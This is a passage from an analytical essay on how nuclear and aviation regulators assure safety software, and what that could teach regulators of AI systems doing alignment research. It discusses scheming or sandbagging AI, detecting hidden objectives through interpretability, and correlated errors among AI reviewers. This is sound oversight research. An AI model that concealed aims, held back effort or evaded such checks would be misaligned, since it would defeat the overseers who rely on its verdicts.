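Greenblatt thinks a lower standard might be enough, mainly because a good first system could improve its successors' alignment and judgment. Given a good start, he tentatively estimates a greater than 90% chance that the AI systems would manage the risks, even with a lead of only a month or so over outside dangers. But a regulator who accepted this reasoning would be relying on the first system to judge models that did not yet exist.

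Carlsmith has a more limited goal, an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts, possibly still under human supervision. Evaluators can judge such a system by its output or by the process behind it, including how developers trained it and how it behaves on tasks that people can check. They need more evidence from one source when the other provides less.

Carlsmith sees three ways to proceed if the system might be scheming. A company could use AI systems without the long-term goals that scheming requires, or find ways to detect and prevent scheming. As a temporary measure, it could also take work from a system it did not trust. It would then have to check the work thoroughly enough to catch sabotage, make sure the system was not deliberately holding back, and close off other ways for it to do harm. He thinks this last approach is much better suited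 to research that can be tested by experiment than to conceptual research.

### Delegating every decision or only some

Greenblatt also allows for deferring on some tasks while people keep control of others. A result in decision theory suggests that this could require far less trust. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) consider a principal who must decide whether to delegate to an agent. Each would choose the option with the highest expected value according to their own beliefs and aims, and the principal is unsure what the agent believes.

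An earlier theorem covers the case where the two have the same aims. The principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision if, and only if, she totally trusts the agent:

E_principal[X | E_agent(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t

Whenever she learns that the agent expects a quantity X to be at least t, she must also expect X to be at least t. X can be any quantity, such as the number of lives a safety measure would save.

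Herrmann and colleagues extend this to agents whose aims may differ from the principal's. They prove, under some technical assumptions, that the principal should delegate every decision only if learning the agent's beliefs and aims would lead her to share its preferences. If she would then prefer one action to another, the agent must prefer it too. Few people could say that a colleague meets this condition, let alone an AI system.

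Delegating one kind of decision is much easier to justify. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a principal thinks that rain is as likely as not. She also believes that the agent always puts the chance at 60% when rain is coming and at 40% when it isn't, which makes it too cautious. Someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. At 50 cents, she expects only to break even if she decides for herself. The agent would buy the ticket only when rain was coming, so delegating gains her 50 cents half the time, or 25 cents on average. At other prices, she does at least as well by delegating as by deciding for herself. Yet she wouldn't adopt the agent's probability as her own. If she learned that the agent had said 60%, she would be sure of rain and would want to buy the ticket even at 90 cents, but the agent would refuse.

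Better information does not always make up for different aims, even in a single decision. In another of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and she gains 2 on average by opening it. Bob learns one value that is not in the box before he chooses. If he wanted what she wants, delegating to him would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, which lowers her average to about 1.92, so Alice should keep the decision.

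An AI system may have options that a person lacks, and Herrmann and colleagues show that this can make delegation more attractive or much more dangerous. Limiting a system's task would therefore also require limiting its tools and access.

The theorems assume the agent has consistent beliefs and aims, which an AI system may not have. They also start from what the principal believes about the agent, and she may be mistaken. She can check past rain forecasts against the weather, but she would have no comparable record of an AI system's verdicts on whether powerful models were scheming. She could therefore easily be wrong about how far to trust it even on that one kind of question.

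### What a written scope could cover

A regulator could define the task of improving a model's score fairly closely. An approval might name the model, the faults to reduce, the benchmarks, the permitted data and the largest acceptable loss of other abilities, and require an evaluator outside the agent's control to compute the scores. It would specify how to tell whether a training method had passed, but many methods could pass, whereas the Arkansas specification set a single correct output for each set of readings. The same approach would work for rerunning a published experiment or writing a proof that a program can check. People would still have to justify the claim that the benchmark measured something important.

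Even tasks that seem well defined can require judgment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an AI system searching another model for dangerous behaviour has to choose what to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret the response. The scope of the approval would also need to specify which of these choices the system could make.

An approval for designing experiments could specify the question, the budget, the tools and the form of the report, but it could not define a good design. It could let an AI system propose experiments and require an expert to accept each one before it ran and to review the interpretation before anyone relied on it. Something other than the AI system would have to enforce the limits, since both agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested exceeded the conference's nine-page limit and ignored instructions about how long to explore.

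A regulator can state precisely what it wants to know about a new model's safety, such as the probability that the model is scheming, but it cannot specify the right answer. Waiting to find out might mean waiting for the catastrophe that the assessment was supposed to prevent. An AI system could still do defined parts of the work, such as recalculating statistics or listing the assumptions that several studies share, and people could check its output against the studies. But someone also has to decide how strong the evidence is as a whole. If a regulator let an AI system make that decision, the regulator would be approving the system's judgment, with no written function to compare it against.

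## How nuclear regulators checked that protection software was correct

At Arkansas, engineers mostly tested the protection software from the outside, which covers only the cases someone thinks to test. At two later plants, Darlington in Canada and Sizewell B in Britain, people also analysed the code itself before regulators let the reactors operate. The NRC came to put more weight on how the developers had worked.

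### Darlington and the tables

The Darlington station, east of Toronto, has four reactors, each with two independent shutdown systems. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid into the heavy water around the fuel channels. Software alone determines when each system shuts down the reactor. To make a shared fault less likely, the developer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), and the operator, Ontario Hydro, wrote the software for one system in FORTRAN and the other in Pascal, and ran them on different computers.

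For *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (1993), Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston interviewed people on both sides of the dispute that followed. In June 1982 the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had no objection in principle to computers, provided the systems stayed as simple as earlier ones. In 1985 its auditors found that the developers were not always following their own plan and had begun coding before they issued the specification. By March 1987 the board was unsure whether the software met the requirements, which the developers had written in a mixture of English and informal code.

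The board hired David Parnas, a computer scientist then at Queen's University in Ontario, who concluded that the documentation was too poor for anyone to review the software properly. He wanted the companies to restructure and rewrite the software. They refused, arguing that the code had a good history and that a rewrite could introduce new errors. In January 1989, with the argument deadlocked and the plant almost ready, Parnas proposed a detailed inspection instead. The inspection would have to show that the code did what the specification required and nothing else.

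*Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes the steps for checking protection software. The companies first rewrote the requirements as mathematical tables. A team of analysts then used the code to make a table for each subprogram, giving its outputs purely in terms of its inputs. A separate team compared the two sets of tables and investigated every difference. Finally, the companies presented the results to the board at a meeting moderated by an independent consultant.

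A made-up example shows what such a comparison can reveal. Suppose a channel should signal a trip when the pressure p reaches 10,000 kilopascals, and should keep signalling until the pressure drops below 9,800, so that the signal doesn't flicker. The requirements table would be:

| Pressure | p < 9,800 | 9,800 ≤ p < 10,000 | p ≥ 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip signal | off | unchanged | on |

Suppose the code switches the signal on if p is greater than 10,000 and off if p is less than 9,800. Its table would be:

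| Pressure | p < 9,800 | 9,800 ≤ p ≤ 10,000 | p > 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip signal | off | unchanged | on |

The conditions in the top row have to cover every possible pressure exactly once, which makes a forgotten case easy to spot. These two tables disagree only when the pressure is exactly 10,000. The channel should signal a trip at that pressure, but the code leaves the signal off if it was already off. Someone who tested the program only at 9,999 and 10,001 would not notice the discrepancy. At Darlington, Ontario Hydro's safety division decided whether each discrepancy mattered, and the engineers changed the code only for those that affected safety.

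Real subprograms were much messier. One example in Kelly's *Parnas Tables*, a talk by a member of the verification team, has only 34 executable lines, but its tables ran to about 21 pages. The teams did nearly everything by hand and used Excel to lay out the tables. The verification took about 35 person-years, with 25 to 30 people working on it at one point. Wassyng, whom the companies hired as a contractor for six weeks, stayed for nearly ten months.

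The participants disagreed about what this work had achieved. Parnas told Craigen and colleagues that ambiguous documentation had caused a major error, which the review found after earlier tests and reviews had missed it. Dominic Chan of AECL, who led the rewriting of the requirements, recalled no major discrepancies and thought the proofs had done little beyond convincing the board. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher hired by Ontario Hydro, recommended a separate analysis that started from dangerous outcomes and worked backwards through the code. The analysis found no error that could cause a hazard but led to 42 changes.

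Kelly's verdict is the harshest. He puts the total cost at more than $30 million, "with no increase in safety", and complains that the proofs did not cover the compiler, the timing or the small operating-system kernel. If Parnas was right about the major error, the claim of no increase in safety is too strong. But the complaint about the compiler is a good one, because a proof about source code cannot rule out mistakes the compiler makes when translating that code into machine code.

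Craigen and colleagues give a much lower figure for the cost. The shutdown computers cost about 16 million Canadian dollars including hardware, and a quarter of that went on verification. They estimate that problems with the shutdown software delayed the licence by at least two or three months, and perhaps by as much as a year, while Ontario Hydro paid $20 million a month in interest. Even the shortest delay would have cost about $40 million, far more than the $1 million Ontario Hydro had expected to save by using computers. Parnas pointed out that vibration and faulty bearings had also delayed the station.

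The board allowed full-power operation in February 1990. In its letter, the board called the software "acceptable for the present" but unsuitable in the longer term, and told Ontario Hydro to redesign it once there was an appropriate standard. In the meantime, according to Wassyng and colleagues, the licence allowed no changes to the software. The board thought it would be hard to judge whether a change was safe without repeating the entire verification.

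For the redesign, the companies wrote the software so that people could check it. They put each feature that was likely to change in its own module, and each subprogram read all its inputs before calculating anything. They also checked the design against the requirements and then the code against the design, instead of checking the code directly against the requirements. Lawford and Wassyng report that a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified most of the functional requirements.

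The regulator's job became easier too. Once the software was finished, the regulator's staff chose a "slice" of it and went through that slice with the developers. Wassyng and colleagues argue that this is enough if the people and the process have already passed inspection, because the developers cannot know beforehand which slice the regulator will choose.

### Sizewell B and the installed code

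At Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor on England's east coast that began operating in 1995, engineers tackled the compiler problem directly. The plant has a computer-based primary protection system with four channels and software from Westinghouse. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, would not consent to the system's use until the operator, Nuclear Electric, made an acceptable safety case. The inspectors wanted evidence of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design and comprehensive testing from prototype to production. A minister told Parliament that they had also met over several years with American, Canadian and French regulators who had assessed similar systems (Hansard, 1992).

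Part of the case was static analysis, which means examining a program without running it. Analysts used a tool called MALPAS, which translates the source code into a simpler language. It then works out the possible paths through each procedure, which inputs affect which outputs, and what each path calculates. The analysts could compare these results with the specification, much as the Canadians compared tables, but a computer did more of the algebra. As at Darlington, they were checking code that others had already written, hence the word "Retrospective" in the title of Ward (1993), *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*.

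The computers in the plant ran machine code stored in memory chips, not this source code. In a 1992 paper that Ward cites, D. J. Pavey and L. A. Winsborrow of Nuclear Electric showed how to demonstrate that the machine code was equivalent to the source. Engineers worked back from the machine code to a form they could compare with the original program, so they did not have to assume that the compiler had worked correctly.

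Engineers also ran tens of thousands of simulated plant events through the protection equipment and compared its responses with those of a separate model. Analysis of the code had made errors less likely but did not by itself give a failure rate. Nuclear Electric originally aimed to show that the system would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The accepted figure is usually given as once in 1,000. This higher rate was tolerable partly because the plant had a second protection system that did not use computers.

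British engineers still use MALPAS. In 2020, the engineering company Atkins won the contract to assess the protection software for two new reactors at Hinkley Point C. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020) reports that the company planned its largest formal proof yet with MALPAS, and that the operator needs the assessment before it can load any fuel. However, O'Halloran, Moffat and colleagues observe in *Extending the State of the Art for the use of Formal Methods* (2025) that such mathematical methods still usually require rare and often expensive skills.

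### Oconee and the development process

*How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure* (Benner and Arndt, 2021) explains the NRC's reasoning for the approach it developed in the 1990s. An analog circuit behaves continuously and predictably, according to physics, so if it works at a sample of input values, it should also work at the values in between. But a small mistake in a program can cause unexpected behaviour at a single value. The NRC concluded that design reviews and tests alone could not provide enough confidence, so in 1997 it revised its review plan to put more emphasis on whether the company had followed a disciplined development process.

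In the same year, a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, published a study that the NRC had commissioned. It named eight issues:

- the effects of digital technology on the plant as a system
- software quality assurance
- common-cause software failure
- methods for assessing safety and reliability
- human factors and the interface between people and machines
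- the approval of commercial hardware and software for nuclear use
- case-by-case licensing
- the adequacy of the technical infrastructure.

The committee wanted quality assurance to focus on the early phases of development. It agreed with the NRC that common-cause software failures were credible, and it recommended including software failures in the plant's overall risk calculations. Benner and Arndt admit that this remains difficult because nobody can yet model software reliability very accurately.

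Oconee, a three-reactor plant in South Carolina, was the first to take a complete replacement of analog protection equipment through the NRC's process. Its owner, Duke, wanted to use computers to trip the reactors and to start emergency cooling. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Duke applied in 2006 but withdrew the application because the supplier, Areva, was still designing the plant-specific software and hardware, and the NRC wanted to see final documents. Duke applied again in January 2008. The NRC approved the change in January 2010, after 142 document submissions, 16 supplements to the application, two rounds of questions and four audits, including two at Areva's test site in Germany.

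The NRC had approved Areva's general-purpose platform in 2000, but the company had changed it since and had to explain the changes. Areva also proposed to check the software partly with a simulation tool that the NRC had never reviewed, and the NRC would not accept this in place of the validation tests it had long required. In the end it accepted factory tests of the system, to avoid further delay. Much of the argument was over whether Areva had produced its evidence in an acceptable way, whereas at Darlington it had been over whether anyone could understand the code.

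### Approval before testing is complete

In December 2018 the NRC introduced an alternative to the Oconee procedure. The owner makes one submission instead of two, once the design is fairly mature, and the NRC can approve the modification before the owner finishes testing the system. The owner therefore gets a decision before paying for the later stages, when a refusal would be much more expensive. The NRC had announced the idea to Congress in a report that appears in its *Other Industries' I&C Regulations* (2019).

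Benner and Arndt explain that NRC inspectors then check the work at the supplier and at the plant as the owner carries it out. If the design changes significantly after approval, the NRC has to review it again. In August 2020 the owner of the Waterford plant in Louisiana applied to modernise its core protection calculators, a kind of system the NRC had first licensed at Arkansas.

This is still prior approval, but the regulator bases it on a design and a plan, and some of the evidence comes later. That works best if the specification already defines what the finished system must do, so that inspectors can check the system against it. An AI company could describe its training plan in the same detail, but neither the company nor the regulator would know before training what abilities or aims the model would have.

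### Whether scrutiny kept old equipment in service

A slow review can also reduce safety if the old equipment is deteriorating. Thomas and Scarola (2018), in *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, call the qualification of digital equipment "a major impediment" to replacing ageing analog systems in American plants. They report that some owners had put off upgrades because of common-cause failure and kept the old systems going with costly maintenance, even as suppliers and spare parts disappeared. Craigen and colleagues found that managers in Canada were also reluctant to replace hardware with software after Darlington, because they feared uncontrollable licensing costs. Analog equipment could also cause problems itself, as it did in the 1990s, when weaknesses in Oconee's analog controls caused unplanned trips.

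Nuclear Engineering International blames Oconee's delay mostly on Duke and Areva, which had departed from long-established NRC guidance and had not provided enough information to justify their alternatives. The NRC told Congress that other high-hazard industries, including aviation and railways, mostly used comparable kinds of diversity to deal with common-cause failure. In 2018 the NRC clarified when plant owners could modify less important digital systems without asking first. Benner and Arndt say the industry found this clarification vital.

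By the time the NRC approved Oconee, all-digital protection systems were already running in France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Britain and other countries. That is some evidence that the American delays were avoidable, but it doesn't show that the scrutiny was excessive, because Britain's Sizewell B had gone through an exceptionally thorough review. Uncertainty about what the regulator would accept seems to have caused more of the delay. At Darlington, the regulator and the utility had no agreed standard until the plant was almost built, and at Oconee, the NRC was issuing new guidance while it reviewed the application.

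### Reading a neural network

An AI researcher based on a neural network has ordinary source code, but most of its behavior depends on billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with those numbers can calculate the network's output for a given input, so in principle someone could write the whole network as one formula, as the Canadians did for each subprogram. But 34 lines of FORTRAN had filled 21 pages, and nobody could read the formula for a large network. For much of alignment research, nobody could write the requirements table to compare it with either.

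One of the British checks would be easy to apply to AI models. A company can compute a digital fingerprint of the approved model and compare it with the installed copy's. Any alteration would almost certainly change the fingerprint, so a match would show that the company was using the model evaluators had tested, though not how the model worked.

The nearest substitute for reading the code is interpretability research, which studies how a trained network produces its outputs. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the network's internal activity to estimate, for example, whether the model treats a statement as false. They can also break this activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and trace how these contribute to an answer. If they suppress a feature and the answer changes as expected, that supports their explanation.

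These methods have had some success. In an Anthropic experiment published in 2025, three of four teams discovered an objective that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. Those three teams could study the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. The experiment therefore supports giving inspectors that access, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. That year, other Anthropic researchers who traced features through a model reported satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The methods may well have improved since then, but a regulator would need far stronger results to treat them as equivalent to the Darlington inspection.

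That inspection also had to show that the code did nothing beyond its specification. This requirement may be the more important one for an AI researcher, because a hidden aim is a kind of extra function. Suppose an AI system concludes that a new model is safe. Interpretability researchers could look for signs that the system was concealing something while reaching that conclusion, and test whether suppressing the relevant features changed its verdict. If the verdict changed, a regulator would have a strong reason to reject it. If the researchers found no signs of concealment, the system might be honest, or their probes might have missed the concealment. Nuclear regulators have little published guidance on how to weigh such evidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls Research*, a list last updated in May 2026, includes criteria for judging safety cases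 for digital systems but nothing on interpretability.

A regulator might instead copy the Canadian audit of a slice by choosing some of the AI system's past decisions and asking the company to explain them from the model's internal activity. At Darlington, a slice was informative because the developers had written all the modules to the same rules and documented each one's purpose. Training follows no such rules, so a convincing explanation of one decision would be much weaker evidence about other decisions.

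## Shared software faults and the backup regulators require

The inspections at Darlington and Sizewell B made coding mistakes less likely, but nobody could guarantee that none remained. If all four channels run the same program, a remaining mistake can cause a common-cause failure, which redundancy does little to prevent.

Suppose that each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and that a trip needs two of the four. The system then fails only when at least three channels fail together. If the failures are independent, the chance of this is about

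4 × 0.001³ = 4 × 10⁻⁹

or 4 in a billion, because there are four ways to pick three channels. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that all four share. Such a failure defeats the whole system, so the chance is at least

0.05 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁵

or 5 in 100,000, which is more than 12,000 times as high. A fifth channel with the same program would hardly change this. A backup that failed once in 100 demands would reduce it to 5 in 10 million, but only if the backup's failures had nothing to do with the main system's.

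One in 1,000 is in a realistic range. *Review and Update of I&C Component Reliability* (Eide, 2016) covers Eagle-21, a Westinghouse digital protection system used at 12 American plants. It estimates that the system's main processor failed about 6 times in 10,000 demands, though this rests on roughly one failure in 2,500 tests. The 5% is only an illustration, and it is harder to determine.

### The American policy

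Regulators worried about shared failures before protection systems had computers. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to check their designs for such failures. Its 1971 design criteria told applicants to consider "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures" of redundant parts.

In July 1993 the NRC's commissioners adopted a policy for digital systems that classed a common-cause failure in software as a "beyond design-basis" event, meaning one too unlikely to count among the accidents a plant must be built to withstand. Applicants still had to analyse such failures, but they could use realistic assumptions about the state of the plant instead of pessimistic ones. If a shared fault could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing either that function or another that could take its place.

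The NRC's staff asked for more flexibility in 2022, including the option of having no diverse automatic backup in some cases. The commissioners agreed, with changes, in May 2023. The policy now has four points:

1. The applicant must assess the plant's diversity and its defence in depth, which means successive layers of protection that would all have to fail before the public came to harm. A riskier system needs a more thorough assessment.
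2. The applicant must analyse each possible common-cause failure, using realistic assumptions, an estimate of risk, or both.
3. The applicant must show that it has reasonably prevented or mitigated the failure, or that the failure adds little risk. If the failure adds significant risk and the applicant cannot show that other measures are adequate, a diverse means is compulsory.
4. The control room must have displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital system, so that operators can start the most important safety functions themselves. An applicant may propose another arrangement if the plant is as safe with it.

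The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), now in its ninth revision, is guidance that tells the agency's reviewers how to apply these points.

### Ruling out a shared fault or living with it

An applicant can try to show that a shared fault is not a concern. One way is to test the system completely, which the guidance defines as trying every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program. Each main computer at Arkansas received 32 readings. If each reading could take only ten values, there would be 10³² combinations, and testing them at a million a second would take about three billion billion years, not counting sequences. The NRC accepts that, apart from a few relatively simple designs, digital systems "cannot be fully tested".

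Another way is to build diversity into the digital system. Two different parts must each be able to perform the safety function alone. They must not share a power supply, memory or communications link whose failure could stop both, or an engineering tool that could introduce a fault into both.

If the applicant cannot rule the fault out, it assumes that the fault occurs during each event in the plant's safety analysis and calculates what would happen. For events that engineers expect during a plant's life, the radiation dose from any release must not exceed 10% of the guideline dose. For rarer accidents, it may reach the full guideline dose, but the containment must remain intact.

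A diverse backup can be a new system, an existing one or an operator. It need not meet every standard for safety equipment if it is good enough for the job. To rely on operators, the applicant has to show that they could act reliably and in time. Their controls should connect downstream of any equipment that the fault could disable, and their displays must not depend on the faulty system, or they might not know that they need to use the controls. According to the guidance, a partial response can be worse than none. If only part of the emergency cooling starts while the display shows success, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if nothing had started.

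In the risk-informed route, analysts assume the shared failure has happened (a probability of 1) and recalculate how often the plant would suffer core damage or a large early release of radioactivity. If the frequency of core damage rises by less than one in a million per year, and that of a large early release by less than one in ten million per year, reviewers can accept ordinary design and verification as sufficient.

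For example, suppose that a fault disables a function that the plant needs once in 1,000 years. If the remaining systems and the operators would fail to prevent core damage once in 10,000 such events, the added risk is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per year

which is below the first threshold. If they would fail once in 100 events, it is 10⁻⁵, ten times the threshold. Nobody has to guess how likely the software is to contain a fault. Analysts do need a good model of everything else in the plant, though, and the guidance cautions that some risk models omit details of digital systems and the connections between them.

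The nuclear industry had pressed for more use of such estimates. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023) argues that diverse backups make a plant more complex, cost money, draw resources away from more important work and miss some sources of common-cause failure. The institute represents the companies that would pay for the backups, but its point about complexity is sound. A second system brings its own faults, which is a reason to choose carefully where to put one. The institute also calls diversity useful where engineering analysis supports it.

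### Britain and the EPR

British regulators asked for more when they assessed the EPR, a pressurised-water reactor from the French companies EDF and Areva. Its main protection system used Teleperm XS, the computer platform that Areva also supplied to Oconee. The designers claimed that this system would fail once in 100,000 demands and that a backup, which also used computers, would fail once in 10,000. The two would fail together about once in a billion demands only if they were independent.

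The regulators challenged the basis for both figures, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and in April 2009 they issued a formal "regulatory issue" on the reactor's control architecture. EDF and Areva agreed to add a backup that did not use computers, and the design for Hinkley Point C includes one. American policy would allow a digital backup if it was unlikely to share the main system's fault.

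John Bickel, a consultant who wrote the article in Nuclear Engineering International, thinks one in a billion is a pointless target, because the control rods themselves are more likely to jam. He breaks the chance of a failed shutdown into parts:

P(failed shutdown) = (P(sensors) + P(computers) + P(breakers)) × P(operator) + P(rods)

By Bickel's figures, the sensors fail once in 10,000 demands, the breakers 1.4 times in 100,000, the operator once in 100 and the rods 1.2 times in a million. If the computers fail 5 times in 10,000, the whole system fails about 7.3 times in a million. Perfect computers would lower that only to about 2.3. Bickel therefore suggests 5 in 10,000 as a sensible goal for the computers, since a lower rate would hardly change the risk of core damage.

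That seems right for a plant with an independent operator. Without the operator, the total for the same computers would be about 6 in 10,000, more than 80 times as high. Bickel can accept a modest goal because he assumes that a person with separate controls will catch 99 failures out of 100.

### Failures in service

The most recent American figures are in the NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, which Idaho National Laboratory prepared and the agency published in June 2026. Plant owners must report significant events to the NRC. Of 1,580 reports from 2016 to 2023, 43 involved digital equipment, with 23 hardware failures and 20 software failures. Digital failures caused 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor trips. Between 2016 and 2023, the digital share of all reports rose from 1.4% to 5.6%, mostly because the total number of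 reports fell. The number of digital failures reported each year rose from five to eight.

About 40% of these failures were in turbine and feedwater controls, while roughly 7% were in reactor protection systems. An unexpected trip also generally means the reactor shut down when it did not need to, which is a nuisance but much less dangerous than a failure to shut down.

An older study by the Electric Power Research Institute, summarised in the NRC report, is more informative about shared faults. It covered 49 events in digital safety systems from 1987 to 2006. In 27 of them the redundant channels shared a defect, but none led to an actual common-cause failure of a whole system. The one potential common-cause failure that involved software was in a self-testing feature, which under certain conditions could have blocked the signal to start emergency cooling. Operators could have started the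 cooling by hand. Eide likewise found no actual common-cause failures in Eagle-21 between 1998 and 2015, but he did find two potential ones, including one in which someone had used the wrong instrument to calibrate a water-level setpoint.

Bickel reviewed 208 event reports from 1979 to 2008 on core protection calculators, the type of system first used at Arkansas, and counted 40 events involving common-cause failure. Nearly all came from calibration, hardware or wrong data, which can affect analog equipment too. He attributes only one to a hidden software error. Programmers had changed the software to switch to a second sensor if the first failed, and to use the last good reading if the second also failed. With several failed sensors, the computer could have kept using an old reading indefinitely. The software ran for more than 2,700 hours before a review found the mistake.

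Bickel's count of one looks low. The penalty-factor error of 1982 was in the same type of computer and falls within the same period, though he may have put it in another category. The categories are not clear-cut. The NRC report describes a 2005 problem with the calculators at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona as a hardware failure, and this may be the event that Bickel calls a software error.

Bickel estimates that the sensor error gave the system about a 2 in 100,000 chance of failing on demand, well within his goal. But the estimate grows the longer an error stays hidden, and after ten years it would have been about 6 in 10,000, above his goal. Two design errors in the relay circuits of the Millstone 1 plant did go unnoticed for about ten years, and Bickel correctly uses them to argue that old equipment has hidden faults too. An analog backup is valuable because its faults are probably different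 from the digital system's.

None of this gives a reliable failure rate. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) also examined a broader industry database with 636 potential digital failures from 1997 to 2023. The cause was unknown for 88% of the hardware failures and 61% of the software failures, and the records often don't show how many devices were in use or how often they had to act. The record is reassuring about how often shared software faults have done harm, but it is weaker evidence of how many remain, because protection systems seldom face a real emergency.

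### Programs written separately

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately, like the two at Darlington, fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to use simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them all on a million random inputs.

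Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

By Knight and Leveson's counts, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million, on average, and a majority of three programs would have failed on about 37. If the programs had failed independently, the second figure would have been about 1. Voting among three separately written programs would therefore have cut failures by a factor of about 19, a substantial gain but far short of the several hundredfold reduction expected from independent failures.

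Some of the students had made the same mistake, and others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs, because parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Critics objected that the programmers were students and that professionals who deliberately chose different methods might do better. They might, but someone would have to demonstrate it for the programs in question. All the versions also depended on one specification, and if it had been wrong, they would have failed together even if every programmer had followed it perfectly. For this reason, the NRC's guidance lists identical requirements and identical software as separate sources of common-cause failure.

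### Copies of a model and models that resemble each other

Several copies of one AI model are like several channels running one program. They have the same trained weights and so the same systematic flaws. Their answers can still vary because models usually generate text partly at random, so a vote among copies can remove occasional errors but not those the model makes consistently.

A copy can still be a useful critic, since finding flaws in a paper is a different task from writing the paper. But in Kirgis and colleagues' study, the copy that reviewed the papers and the copies that wrote them had the same trouble telling fatal flaws from minor ones.

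Models from different companies are more like Knight and Leveson's students. Separate teams build them, but train them on much of the same public text, by similar methods, and sometimes on the output of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the most accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

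In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues likewise found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also found that a model acting as judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. If the trend towards similar mistakes continues, replacing an AI reviewer with a more capable one could make the review less independent.

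Both studies tested models that are now well over a year old, mostly on questions with known answers. Errors in research judgment could be more or less correlated than errors on those questions. Made-up numbers show why the correlation matters. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss a fatal flaw in 10% of the papers that have one. If they err independently, all three miss the flaw in 0.1% of those papers. If all three share half of their misses, they all miss it in about 5%, or 50 times as often.

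### A diverse check on a research judgment

For parts of alignment research, a diverse check is easy to find. A program that checks proofs is unlikely to make the same mistake as the AI system that wrote the proof. An experiment can contradict a prediction even if every model made the same one, and researchers can rerun an analysis with separately written code on new data.

A conclusion that draws on many results, such as a verdict that a new model is safe, is harder to check. Researchers could use different kinds of evidence, for example by comparing how the model behaves with what they can detect inside it. An analog pressure trip could back up the Arkansas computers in a similar way, by measuring something else. But both kinds of evidence about the model could depend on one theory of how such models work, like the ten papers that Bowkis and colleagues imagine.

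Human experts are the obvious alternative, and the NRC's conditions for relying on operators carry over fairly well. The experts would need the original data and enough time to review it. Someone who reads only the AI system's summary is like an operator whose display gets its readings from the failed computer. It would also help if the experts formed an opinion before seeing the system's answer. Even then, they would not be fully independent of the system, since human graders may have passed their own blind spots on to it during training. If a question has no agreed answer, a disagreement between the experts and the system would not show which was wrong.

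The check could have a simpler job than the research, however. A backup trip only has to get the rods into the core, which is safe even if the alarm was false, so it does not have to calculate the DNBR correctly. Similarly, a reviewer could give a company good reason not to rely on the AI system's estimate of a model's safety yet, without having a better estimate. The company could then delay the model or restrict its use. That would be burdensome if reviewers raised many false alarms, and it would not work in the kind of emergency Greenblatt describes, where waiting is dangerous too.

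A regulator could also borrow the NRC's practice of assuming the failure and asking what happens next. If an AI system wrongly concludes that a training method reduces sycophancy in a small model, later tests will probably reveal the mistake before it does much harm, but if it wrongly concludes that a powerful model is not scheming, there may be nothing else to prevent a catastrophe. In the second case, the NRC's third point would require the company to provide a diverse means or show that some other measure was adequate. Showing that the means was diverse enough would be harder for the company than for a reactor owner, because engineers can trace which power supplies and programs two protection systems share, while nobody can yet list everything two AI models have learned in common.

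## How DO-178C assures flight software through its development process

Nuclear regulators ask what would happen if protection software failed, and often want a second way to do its job. Aircraft designers also plan for failures, and many fly-by-wire aircraft carry more than one kind of flight-control computer. But the FAA and EASA judge the software itself mostly by its development process, and DO-178C describes what they expect of that process.

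RTCA, an American standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publish DO-178C jointly. The first edition, DO-178, appeared in 1982. DO-178B, a complete rewrite, followed in 1992, and DO-178C updated that text in 2011 without changing its approach. Companies do not have to use DO-178C. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), a company may propose another method, but it has to show that the method ensures an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA has to approve it.

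### From a hazard to a software level

Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown. They reduce lift, which puts more of the aircraft's weight on its wheels and makes the brakes more effective. Suppose a manufacturer wants software to raise them automatically.

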